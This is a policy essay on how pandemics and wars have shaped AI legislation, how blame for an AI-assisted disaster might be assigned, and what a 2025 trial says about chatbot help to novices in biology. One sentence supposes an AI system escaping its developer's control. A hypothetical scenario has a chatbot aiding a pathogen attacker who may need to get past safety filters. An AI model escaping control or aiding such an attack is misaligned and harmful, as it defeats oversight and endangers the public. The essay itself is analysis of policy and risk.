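The percentages for COVID-19 may be too low. DeLeo and colleagues seem to have read them directly from the regression coefficients, which are 0.706 for Congress and 3.394 for the newspaper. In the usual form of this regression, a coefficient is the logarithm of a ratio. COVID-19 would then have multiplied the measure for Congress by e^0.706, or about 2, and the number of newspaper stories by e^3.394, or about 30. Either way, the effect was much larger in the press than in Congress, so news coverage alone would be a poor measure of how much legislative time a crisis takes.

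The number of cases is also a poor guide to how much attention Congress gives different diseases. Eight more cases of avian influenza were associated with a rise in congressional attention almost half as large as the rise associated with 1.7 million more cases of COVID-19. Members were presumably reacting to how serious avian influenza might become.

However, these data cannot show whether Congress became more interested in catastrophic risks in general, because all five search terms are names of diseases. A speech about nuclear war or AI would not have counted. The estimate for COVID-19 also comes from only nine months of data, during the most alarming part of the pandemic. The study is still good evidence that the pandemic itself took over the agenda, which crowding out would require.

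DeLeo and colleagues sort outbreaks by how quickly cases build up and how long the effects last, to explain why so much attention led to so little prevention. Avian influenza built up slowly and lasted for years, which gave officials time to reconsider how the government would manage a pandemic and who would be liable for a vaccine's side effects. The researchers would expect few lessons from an outbreak like SARS, which built up quickly and was mostly over within months. COVID-19 built up quickly and lasted, so legislators spent their time on relief. Writing in early 2021, the researchers thought Congress would probably reform the public health system once the pandemic receded.

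### What the states did with the attention

Most of the same researchers later looked for that kind of reform in the states, which are mainly responsible for public health in the United States. For *Learning from Crisis*, Anderson, Albright and colleagues searched a national database for COVID-19 bills in all 50 state legislatures from 2020 to 2022. Health was the most common subject, with 1,191 bills, followed by budgets with 597.

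Within health, they examined 373 bills on public health more closely. States enacted 68 of them, or 18 percent. The sponsors made a large difference:

| Sponsors | Bills introduced | Bills enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats only | 162 | 20 | 12% |
| Republicans only | 145 | 20 | 14% |
| Both parties | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| Other or unknown | 16 | 5 | 31% |

Bipartisan bills may have passed more often because they were less ambitious, so the table does not prove that finding a sponsor from the other party would get a controversial bill passed. Anderson and colleagues suspect that many of the partisan bills were political statements that their sponsors did not expect to become law.

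By comparison, Stanford HAI found that state legislators passed only one in 50 of the bills with AI provisions they considered in 2021. The two figures cover different periods and come from different databases, but they suggest that a bill about the crisis had a much better chance of passing than an AI bill.

Even so, only a handful of the 68 laws improved the states' ability to respond to another outbreak. New York and Connecticut ordered studies, and New Jersey required data on cases and deaths in care homes. Several other states made a strong response harder. Indiana banned government agencies from requiring proof of vaccination, Georgia banned state and local vaccine mandates, and some states limited their governors' emergency powers. Some lawmakers had concluded from the pandemic that the government had done too much.

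Anderson and colleagues found no clear link between the number of public health bills in a state and its COVID-19 cases or hospital admissions. The most active states tended to be those where Joe Biden won a larger share of the vote in 2020. This comparison is descriptive and does not account for other differences between states, such as how many staff a legislature has. If AI regulation becomes similarly partisan, the number of deaths in a disaster may be a poor predictor of where new rules will pass.

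### Whether concern spread to other catastrophes

The clearest sign of wider attention is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of the worst risks over the next 30 years, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published the assessment in October 2024, and AI was one of the six hazards it covered.

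The pandemic is a plausible cause of the act but not the only one. Senators introduced the bill in June 2022, more than two years after the outbreak and four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when people were also worried about nuclear war. The act directs agencies to assess and plan for risks, which costs little and offends almost nobody, but it gives no agency the power to regulate AI.

Britain shows a similar pattern. In a December 2021 report on extreme risks, a House of Lords committee on risk planning argued that the government should prepare for disasters in general as well as for particular ones. A year later, the government published a resilience framework and created the post of head of resilience. Its biological security strategy of June 2023 was narrower and replaced one from 2018, so British concern about biological threats cannot all be due to COVID-19. These documents are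 fairly good evidence that officials began to consider a wider range of disasters, but much weaker evidence that the public did.

Spending on prevention did not keep up with this attention. In September 2021, the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness, but Congress never provided most of the money. In August 2025, under President Trump, the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million.

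Institutions were also easier to create than to keep. In December 2022, Congress set up a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, which partly fulfilled the prediction of public health reform. In 2025, the Trump administration left it without staff. Agencies often outlast public interest, but this one was small, new and dependent on the president. An AI safety office created after a catastrophe could be left without staff in the same way unless it had its own budget and duties that other people relied on.

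Some lasting health rules did follow the pandemic. In 2024, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) amended the International Health Regulations, the existing treaty rules on outbreaks, and added an alert level for a pandemic emergency. The changes took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States.

The more ambitious WHO Pandemic Agreement took longer. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, but left one of the hardest issues, how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and what vaccines and treatments they would get in return, to an annex. Countries could not sign the agreement until the assembly had adopted the annex, and 60 would then have to ratify the agreement before it took effect. More than five years after the outbreak, it did not yet bind anyone.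 If a pandemic that killed millions led to binding rules on pandemics this slowly, the general concern it leaves behind is unlikely to produce binding rules on AI.

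## Checking the estimate against Russia's invasion of Ukraine

COVID-19 probably delayed the EU's AI law by a few months at most. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, ten months after the European Commission proposed that law. Armies use AI for drones, targeting and intelligence, so AI has much higher crisis proximity in a war. A war, unlike a pandemic, may therefore change what governments want from AI, even if they keep it on the agenda. An analyst who only counts bills would miss that change.

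### The AI Act kept moving

To become law, the AI Act needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate. The Council's *Timeline* gives the dates of the proposal, the agreement and the Council's decisions. The table adds Parliament's votes and the state of the war.

| Date | Step in the AI Act | The war at the time |
|---|---|---|
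| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | Russia has massed troops near Ukraine |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | Russia is bombing Ukraine's power grid |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Ukraine has begun a counteroffensive |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach agreement | EU leaders are about to approve membership talks with Ukraine |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the law | American aid to Ukraine is stuck in Congress |
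| 21 May 2024 | Council gives final approval | Russia has begun a new offensive near Kharkiv |

The EU gave final approval 27 months after the invasion. If the war had slowed the work by a quarter throughout, in line with the rough estimate from Germany, the EU would have needed about 20 months in peacetime and finished in November 2023.

The dates alone cannot rule out a delay of almost seven months, but other causes explain the slow periods better. *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, by the digital rights network EDRi, describes a long fight between parliamentary committees over who would lead the negotiations. That fight ended in late 2021, before the invasion. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and raised new questions about general-purpose models. Several governments were still arguing over those questions a year later.

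The EU agreed on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, a month after the invasion, and on the Digital Services Act a month after that. The AI Act took 37 months from proposal to adoption, less than the EU's general data protection law, which had taken more than four years.

One reason may be that the Council divides its work among specialised groups. Its telecoms working party handled the AI Act and met on it eight times between July and mid-November 2021, according to the Council's progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). After the invasion, other officials did most of the work on sanctions and weapons. Heads of government had less time for AI, but most of the drafting did not need them. A legislature that sends everything through a few leaders or a single floor schedule would have less protection against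 this kind of disruption.

### The military exclusion came first

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main parts of this exclusion predate Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the war was not the reason for them.

The European Commission's *White paper on artificial intelligence*, from February 2020, already left out military uses. The April 2021 proposal also excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". In November 2021 the government of Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, added an exclusion for national security.

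*Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), by ECNL, a centre for non-profit law that opposed the change, sets out the reasons the Slovenian draft gave for it. The draft described international law as the better framework for deciding when an army may use lethal force. For national security, it cited the EU treaty, which makes each member state solely responsible for its own security.

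Russia was massing troops again by November 2021, so that date does not completely separate the exclusion from the threat of war, but an earlier draft of a different law does. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the wording to the Council's 2021 draft of the ePrivacy Regulation, on the confidentiality of electronic communications, and describes that draft as a response to a 2020 ruling by the EU's top court. The court had said that the national security exception covered only what governments do themselves, so EU law still applied when they made private companies take part.

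Governments wanted an exception that also covered private companies. The Council included one in the ePrivacy draft it agreed in February 2021, before Russia's first large troop build-up that spring. The AI Act repeats that exception almost word for word, applying it "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities".

The invasion could still have helped to keep or broaden the exclusion. In December 2022, ministers adopted a position that added "defence" to the exclusion, alongside "military" and "national security". The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the press release on that position, does not mention the war. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* says only that a number of member states wanted the exemptions.

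Leaked minutes give a better idea of what those states wanted. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, the French ambassador said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France. Some of these countries had good reason to fear Russia, but Hungary's government was the friendliest to Russia in the EU. The purposes that Maggiore and colleagues report are mostly about policing: surveillance in public places, border control and crime prediction.

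In April 2022, the Council announced that the Digital Services Act would include a new crisis mechanism, citing Russia's aggression and the manipulation of information online. The lack of any similar statement about the AI Act is fairly good evidence that the war was not the main reason for its exclusion. The evidence is weaker on whether the war made opponents in Parliament more willing to give way, because negotiators seldom write that down.

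### Money moved toward defence

European governments have greatly increased defence spending since 2022, and some of the new programmes pay for AI. Some measures are much more closely linked to Ukraine than others.

| Measure | Date and size | Evidence of a link to Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's special fund for its armed forces | Announced 27 February 2022; €100 billion | Strong. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced it three days after the invasion and in response to it. |
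| NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, DIANA | Agreed June 2021 | Weak. NATO leaders agreed on it eight months before the invasion. |
| NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in such companies | Agreed June 2021; launched June 2022 with €1 billion | Weak for the idea. The number of countries taking part rose from 17 before the invasion to 22 at the launch. |
| EU options for research with both civilian and military uses | White paper, January 2024; no new money | Mixed. It came in a package on economic security, along with controls on exports and foreign investment. |
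| Looser lending rules at the European Investment Bank | May 2024 | Fairly strong. EU leaders had asked for a change that March, when they were discussing Ukraine and Europe's defence. |
| The ReArm Europe plan | March 2025; up to €800 billion | Strong, but the United States had also just suspended military aid to Ukraine, and Europeans doubted that it would defend them. |

The largest sums have the least to do with AI. Less than 1 percent of Germany's fund was for research and AI. The €800 billion is mostly permission to borrow, since it consists of €150 billion in EU loans and an estimated €650 billion that member states could spend if the EU relaxed its budget rules. The bank's change is smaller but more relevant to AI companies. The bank dropped its rule that it would finance a technology with both civilian and military uses only if more than half of the expected revenue was civilian.

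China is at least as plausible a motive for the NATO programmes. NATO leaders agreed on them at a summit in June 2021, where they also said that China's ambitions presented "systemic challenges" to the international order. The EU had also set up its European Defence Fund before the invasion, with about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027.

EU officials give different reasons. QOSHE's *The Chicken or the Egg* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, presented a defence package in November 2025 by saying that the war in Ukraine showed how fast defence technologies change. Two months later, Andrius Kubilius, the defence commissioner, said at a conference on military AI that the EU was behind the United States and China in investment. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life* quotes him and describes the wars in Ukraine and the Middle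 East as the background. The motives are hard to separate, because a programme can begin because of competition with China and be funded because of the war in Ukraine.

In at least one case, the money for the war came partly out of civilian research. In February 2024, EU leaders revised the EU's long-term budget to give Ukraine €50 billion in loans and grants. They also added €1.5 billion to the European Defence Fund and cut €2.1 billion from Horizon Europe, the main civilian research programme. Horizon Europe covers every field of science, so nobody can say how much of the €2.1 billion would have gone to AI safety.

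### AI companies changed their rules for other reasons

Several American AI companies loosened their limits on military use in 2024 and 2025. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It cited its work with the Pentagon's research agency on cybersecurity tools as an example of a permitted use. That June, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence.

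Meta opened its Llama models to American defence and security agencies in November 2024 and argued that American open models should beat Chinese ones. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military were using Llama. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and two of its executives cited a global competition for leadership in AI.

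None of these explanations gives Ukraine a prominent place. All four changes came almost two years or more after the invasion, and they gave the companies access to a large customer, the Pentagon, which in the summer of 2025 awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Ukraine had shown that commercial software could matter in a war, which probably made military work more acceptable to the companies' staff. But the stated reasons and the timing suggest that China and commercial interest mattered more.

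### How securitisation displaces an issue

Securitisation means treating an issue as a matter of national security. The political scientist Daniel Mügge treats it as a matter of degree in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023). A technology becomes more securitised as people increasingly see it as a threat, a weak point or a tool of defence, and as that view increasingly outweighs other concerns, such as individual rights or economic gain. The technology itself does not have to change. In AI policy, securitisation has four parts, which can come in any order.

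In February 2025, Britain narrowed the goals of its AI Safety Institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute and saying that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept testing advanced models.

Different agencies get involved in AI policy. EEAS (2025), a paper by the EU's military staff, cites a discussion paper on AI in foreign and defence policy. That discussion paper was for the Political and Security Committee, a group of ambassadors, which adopted conclusions a week later. These ambassadors are likely to have different priorities from the telecoms officials who negotiated the AI Act.

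Less of the work is public. The military staff's paper carries the Council's "LIMITE" mark, which restricts who may see it, but so does the 2021 progress report on the civilian AI Act, so the mark alone proves little. Keeping the final rules or the results of safety tests secret would be more significant.

Finally, security bodies and their suppliers gain exemptions from the ordinary rules. EU governments had drafted their exemption before the invasion and before most of the new defence programmes existed.

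This is a form of displacement even when AI stays on the agenda. Suppose a parliament considers ten AI bills a year, all on civilian safety. After a war begins, it still considers ten, but five are about buying drones. Civilian safety then gets half as much attention, but a count of AI bills wouldn't show the change. To detect it, an analyst would have to sort the bills by purpose and note which committee handles each one.

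By that test, the EU has only partly securitised AI. The AI Act remained a law about products and rights. Ideas on Europe's *Tracing Military AI in the EU* goes further, arguing that the EU treats AI with both civilian and military uses mainly as a matter of markets and industry, and leaves the military side in the background. In the year of the invasion, Mügge thought the war had revived an older view of politics centred on state power, but called its effect on AI governance an open question.

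### Weaker rules or a stronger state

Critics say that securitisation weakens rules meant to protect civilians. ECNL warned that systems banned under the AI Act could return under the label of national security. It cited Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold for security purposes and that governments allegedly abused in police work. *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution* (Chander and Gürses, 2024) argues that the EU's wider digital agenda strengthens securitisation through military and law enforcement projects.

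The argument can also affect laws with no military exemption. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they turn ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival. It quotes Amazon's advice to the US government that economic and security interests are best served by "policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". A company that opposes a rule for commercial reasons can then present its opposition as patriotic.

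Supporters of military AI would reply that it should be exempt. Encompass's *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* argues that European states should not limit their armies' use of new technology, citing the war and the challenge from China.

The exemption may also be narrower in practice than its critics fear. As Verfassungsblog explains, a system that both an intelligence agency and the police use must still comply with the AI Act. Data protection law also still applies in many cases where private companies supplied the personal data. A developer who wanted to avoid the rules would therefore have to build a separate version for security agencies, which may not be profitable. Experts whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the exemptions matter. A Dutch digital rights lawyer expected them to have little effect because national constitutions still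 protect people, while a Belgian professor pointed out that such protection usually comes after the harm is done.

On the opposing view, security concerns give governments powers they could not otherwise get. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) examines four EU measures, including the Chips Act and a law on critical raw materials. It finds that the Commission won over business opponents by presenting intervention as protection for the single market. The Commission gained influence in an area that member states usually guard, although limited money and disagreements among those states held it back.

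Governments have also controlled AI itself in some cases. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models, on national security grounds. This restriction was binding, and it came when Congress had passed no general law on AI companies. Mügge adds that fear of an arms race can make governments more eager to reach international agreements.

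The critics currently have more direct evidence, at least in the EU, where the exemption is in the text of the law. The EU measures on chips and raw materials give officials influence over what AI companies need, but do not require anyone to test a model before releasing it. If a government later requires such a test, knowing who owns the chips will make it easier to enforce.

The result probably also depends on the country. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the EU and China, finds that all three describe AI safety and risk similarly but have very different rules. In China, for instance, AI security is tied to social stability and control of information. An analyst who forecasts that AI will become a security issue therefore can't predict much about the resulting law without knowing which institutions will write it.

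### AI laws during later wars

The Gaza war began in October 2023. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI later that month, and Britain opened the first international AI safety summit two days after that. The EU agreed on the AI Act in December. In June 2025, Israel and Iran fought for twelve days and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A week after the ceasefire, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed block on state AI laws from a budget bill. All of this work was under way before the fighting started, so it shows that a war need not stop AI policy, but it doesn't show that new proposals would do as well.

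The Iran war of 2026 is a harder test for the United States, which was fighting in it. President Trump launched the war in late February, and a shaky ceasefire began in early April, according to CBS News' *House Republicans pull vote on Iran war resolution that appeared to have* (2026). During those months, the EU moved quickly on the "AI omnibus", a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) records that the Council settled its position on 13 March and Parliament voted on its position on 26 March. They agreed on a text on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as McGinley (2026) reports in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, and the Council followed on 29 June.

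The new law mostly gave companies more time. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or policing, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. One of Parliament's lead negotiators said it would "pause the high-risk requirements", according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The proposal came three months before the war, so the war does not explain the delay. Lawmakers moved quickly because the original rules would have taken effect on 2 August.

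The Iran war took up much time in Washington. The House of Representatives tied 212 to 212 in May on a resolution to end it, then passed one for the first time in June, according to WTOP News' *House approves war powers resolution to halt military action against Iran* (2026). It passed another in July and a third in September, the last by 220 votes to 204, according to Arab News' *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). In July the House also backed a budget plan with $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, mostly for the war, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in Arabic.

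AI legislation stalled over the same period. By mid-September, some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But Congress still had time for business unrelated to Iran. WTOP News reported that the Senate began debating a bill of roughly $70 billion for immigration enforcement in the week of the June vote. Congress had also failed to pass a general AI law in years when the United States was not at war. Disagreement over AI is therefore a more likely cause of the stalemate than lack of time, although the war cannot have helped.

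For a war abroad, a starting estimate that cuts a bill's yearly chance of passing by a quarter looks too high, especially if the bill has a deadline or a specialised group working on it. A tenth may be closer, though that is a judgement. In the earlier example, cutting the yearly chance from 20 percent to 18 percent for 18 months would lower the bill's chance of passing within three years from 49 percent to only 47 percent. The chance that the bill will gain a military exemption needs a separate estimate, and in the EU an exemption is likely even in peacetime.

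A country under attack would probably lose much more time. But Ukraine's digital ministry published a plan for regulating AI in October 2023, in the second year of the full-scale war. The plan began with voluntary tools for companies and left a binding law for later.

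## Deciding whether a disaster counts as an AI disaster

COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine were easy to classify as non-AI disasters because hardly anyone claimed that AI had caused either. A disaster in which AI played some part is harder to classify, because public belief about the cause, the evidence and the legal definition of an AI incident may all differ. Officials respond first to what the public believes, so the evidence and the legal definitions mostly affect how long people keep believing it.

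### Four types of causal story

The political scientist Deborah Stone set out the theory of causal stories in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). She argued that people treat a bad condition as bad luck until they see it as something humans caused and can change, at which point it becomes a political problem.

Stone classified causal stories by whether somebody directed the action and whether somebody intended the result. This gives four types, and each implies a different remedy:

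- In an accident, nobody directed the events or wanted the result. An earthquake is the obvious case. The victims get relief, and the government may prepare better for the next one.
- Intention means that somebody acted deliberately and wanted the harm, or knew of it and went ahead. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on Stone's theory, gives the example of cigarette makers that kept selling tobacco after they had evidence that it was harmful. The remedy is to punish the culprit or ban the activity.
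- Inadvertence means that somebody acted deliberately without intending the harm. It covers both carelessness and side effects that nobody foresaw. Congress passed a school law in 2001 to close gaps between pupils, for instance, and schools then neglected art, history and music. The remedy may be a revised policy, a safety rule or compensation, depending on how careless the person was.
- Mechanism means that somebody intended a result but left a machine, or a person following orders, to bring it about. The textbook chapter also puts mechanical faults here. In 2018, an official in Hawaii mistakenly sent out a missile warning, and the state blamed a flaw in the alert system for the slow correction. The remedy is to redesign the system and hold its designers responsible.

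If a chatbot helps an attacker, the developer's role is closer to inadvertence than to what Stone called a mechanical cause. Stone described mechanical causes as things "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences", which seems to fit chatbots, but developers don't train them to help attackers. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would be harder to classify. Stone counted machines that run amok as accidents, and the developer would welcome that label, but its critics would dispute it.

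People who want change try to present a harm as careless or intentional rather than accidental, so that somebody has to stop, pay or go to prison. People who face blame argue that it was an accident or that somebody else intended it. In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Critics blamed poor maintenance and safety equipment that was out of use, while the company blamed sabotage by a worker. The critics' explanation was a reason to make stricter rules for chemical plants, while the company's was a reason to prosecute one man.

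*Establishing Causality*, another textbook chapter, advises policymakers to find the cause of a problem and then choose a solution that fits it. According to Stone, people often start with a solution instead, then tell a story that leads to it. She thought a story was more likely to prevail if prominent people promoted it, it fitted widely held values, and its remedy didn't require a radical shift of wealth or power.

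### Disputes over significance and blame

Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, in *Crisis exploitation* (2009), call these struggles framing contests. People argue over how significant the event is. Some dismiss it as an unfortunate incident that requires no change, some see a grave threat and defend existing policy against it, and some see proof that existing policy has failed. People also argue over who is to blame, and the answer depends largely on whether the cause seems to lie outside the government's control or in its own neglect.

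Wide agreement that an event matters is weak evidence that AI policy will change. After an attack, a government might agree that the danger is grave but blame a foreign group and leave its AI policy unchanged. An AI company might agree too, but argue that the attack shows why responsible companies need to stay ahead of reckless ones.

### One outbreak, five stories

Suppose an attacker releases a pathogen and 300 people die. Investigators find that he consulted a chatbot for months. The chatbot ran on an open-weight model, meaning the developer had published the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone could download it, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The developer had done little testing for biological risks. A laboratory supplier sold the attacker materials without checking who he was, and the health agency took two weeks to recognise the outbreak. Each of these facts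 supports a different explanation of the disaster.

| Story | Stone's type | Who gains | Law it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist misused an ordinary tool | Intention | Police and intelligence agencies; AI developers | Harsher penalties and more surveillance |
| A developer released a model without proper testing | Inadvertence (carelessness) | Advocates of AI regulation; victims' lawyers; firms that test models | Compulsory testing before release; liability for harm |
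| Open weights put a dangerous capability beyond recall | Inadvertence (a side effect of openness) | Developers that keep their weights private; officials who want export controls | Licences or limits for publishing weights |
| A supplier sold to anyone who paid | Inadvertence (carelessness) | Biosecurity groups; suppliers that already check customers; AI developers | Compulsory checks on customers and orders |
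| A health agency reacted too slowly | Inadvertence, or accident in the agency's own version | Opposition politicians; researchers who want better disease monitoring; AI developers | Money for preparedness; reform of the agency |

AI developers as a group gain from three of the five stories, because the remedy would apply to someone else. They would disagree about open weights, since a rule against publishing them would hurt some companies and protect others from having to compete with free models. Advocates of AI regulation may also disagree, because some would want to restrict open models and others would want the same tests for every model.

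People would probably accept the terrorist story first. Police can often name a suspect within days, while a developer's testing records may stay private for months. The story also meets Stone's conditions, because almost everyone wants to punish a mass murderer and doing so doesn't burden any industry. It could still lead to an AI law if police asked for powers to make companies identify their users and report suspicious conversations. Such a law would regulate AI users but change little about the models.

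Investigators may find it easier to prove that a commercial chatbot helped an attacker than that an open model did, even if the open model helped more. A company may have a record of every question the attacker asked on its website, but if he ran the model on his own computer, he may have had the only record and destroyed it. Commercial records have gaps too. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that companies can't always monitor what users give a model, and that storing user data raises privacy concerns.

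All five stories could be true at once, yet people tend to pick one factor as "the cause" and treat the rest as background. *What Caused the Bhopal Gas Tragedy* discusses a standard example from philosophy, in which people say that a spark caused a fire, although the fire also needed oxygen. The choice depends partly on whether somebody broke a rule or other norm, according to a body of research cited in *Cause and Burn*.

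This suggests that a modest AI law could change who gets the blame for a later disaster. People would more easily see a developer as the cause if it had skipped a safety test required by law than if the test was optional and other developers skipped it too. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments mostly use short invented stories, and members of Congress have stronger reasons than experimental subjects to blame one culprit over another.

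### Three tests of causation

An investigator can ask whether an attack would have happened without AI, whether AI made it more likely, or whether AI contributed materially to it. These questions can lead to different conclusions about the same attack.

The but-for test is lawyers' name for the question of whether the disaster would have happened anyway. *Causation, Meaning, and Communication* gives the philosophers' version, in which A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. To apply the test, investigators have to judge what the attacker would have done with only a search engine and textbooks. The test can also give an odd result when two sources supply the same help. If the chatbot and a manual each gave the attacker the answer he needed, removing just one of them would not have stopped him, so neither counts as a cause.

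Whether a disaster counts as an AI disaster also depends on how investigators describe it. If the chatbot let the attacker finish his preparations in one year instead of three, he might have attacked anyway, but later, and police would have had two more years to catch him. Ladkin cites a broad US Air Force definition, which counts anything as a cause if removing it would have prevented the accident or reduced the damage. By that definition, the chatbot, the supplier and the slow health agency could all be causes of the deaths. Aviation reports also separate causes from "contributory factors", though Ladkin points out that they use no formal notion of cause. An official inquiry might list AI as a cause or a contributory factor, and that choice would affect news coverage.

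Asking whether AI raised the chance of an attack means comparing many people who have AI with many similar people who don't. This is the right comparison for a legislator deciding whether to restrict a model, because the law will apply to everyone who might misuse the model. It is less informative about a single attack, because AI could make attacks more likely in general even if the attacker in that case got a wrong answer from a chatbot and ignored it.

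Under the test of material contribution, a disaster counts as an AI disaster if AI's help was more than a trivial part of what happened. In a 1956 case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, Britain's House of Lords considered a steelworker who had fallen ill from dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The Lords held the employer liable because the dust from that source had contributed materially to the disease, even though the worker could not show that he would have stayed well without it. A chatbot that corrected an attacker's mistakes could meet the same standard, even if the attacker also used books and videos. The test's weakness is that "material" has no numerical threshold, which leaves plenty of room for argument.

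Suppose the chatbot solved a problem that had delayed the attacker for weeks, but he had already ordered a manual with the same solution. The chatbot contributed materially and probably raised his chance of success, since he might have misread the manual. But the attack would probably have happened without it. A newspaper could correctly report that AI helped him, even if the developer correctly replied that he hadn't needed it.

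### Calculating AI's share

If researchers know how much AI raises the chance of success, they can work out what share of successes to attribute to it. Suppose 1,000 people attempt something difficult. Without AI, 10 would succeed, and with AI, 14 do. The risk ratio, or RR, is the risk with AI divided by the risk without it, here 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4. Four of the 14 successes are extra, which is 29 percent. In general:

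share attributable to AI = (risk with AI − risk without AI) ÷ risk with AI = 1 − 1/RR

An RR of 1 gives a share of zero, an RR of 2 gives 50 percent, and an RR of 10 gives 90 percent. Some American courts have used an RR of 2, a doubling of risk, as the point at which a toxic exposure more likely than not caused a person's illness.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The tasks stood in for skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. They gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,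 and gave the other 76 access to only the internet.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with chatbots did so, compared with five of the 76 without. These numbers are too small to show much either way. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40 percent would succeed with chatbots and 19 percent without.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to pool all five tasks. The model gave an RR of 1.42 for a "typical" task, which they round to 1.4. The table converts their estimates into shares, with 95 percent intervals.

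| What Hong and colleagues estimated | Risk ratio | Share attributable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | None (none to 62%) |
| Completing the three core tasks, from the model | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 24% (none to 57%) |
| Succeeding at a typical task, from the model | 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) | 29% (none to 62%) |

When the RR is below 1, the formula gives a negative result. An RR of 0.74 gives −35 percent, which would mean that chatbots made people less likely to succeed, so AI contributed nothing to the successes. The model's estimated probability that chatbots help with a typical task was about 86 percent. The evidence therefore favours some contribution from AI, but it is also consistent with no contribution, or with one large enough to account for most of the successes.

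### Why the trial cannot settle a real case

The 29 percent estimate is for novices using mid-2025 models on separate tasks. Several differences between those conditions and a real attack could change the figure substantially, so if police found that an attacker had used a chatbot, it would be wrong to say that AI was 29 percent responsible.

The attacker might be an expert. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from chatbots because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers, though an expert might also need less help. The attacker might also use a newer and better model than those in the trial. But the models in the trial had their safety filters switched off, and an attacker using a commercial chatbot would normally have to get past such filters.

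Succeeding at a task is also very different from succeeding at an attack. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and nobody was trying to stop them. The trial also doesn't support the idea that the benefit of chatbots compounds across tasks. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate was that chatbots multiplied the chance of success by only 1.32. If they multiplied it by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7, and AI's share would be 64 percent.

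The trial also could not measure whether AI leads more people to try, because the researchers paid everyone to take part. If chatbots doubled the number of attempts and multiplied the success rate by 1.4, the overall RR would be 2.8 and AI's share would again be 64 percent.

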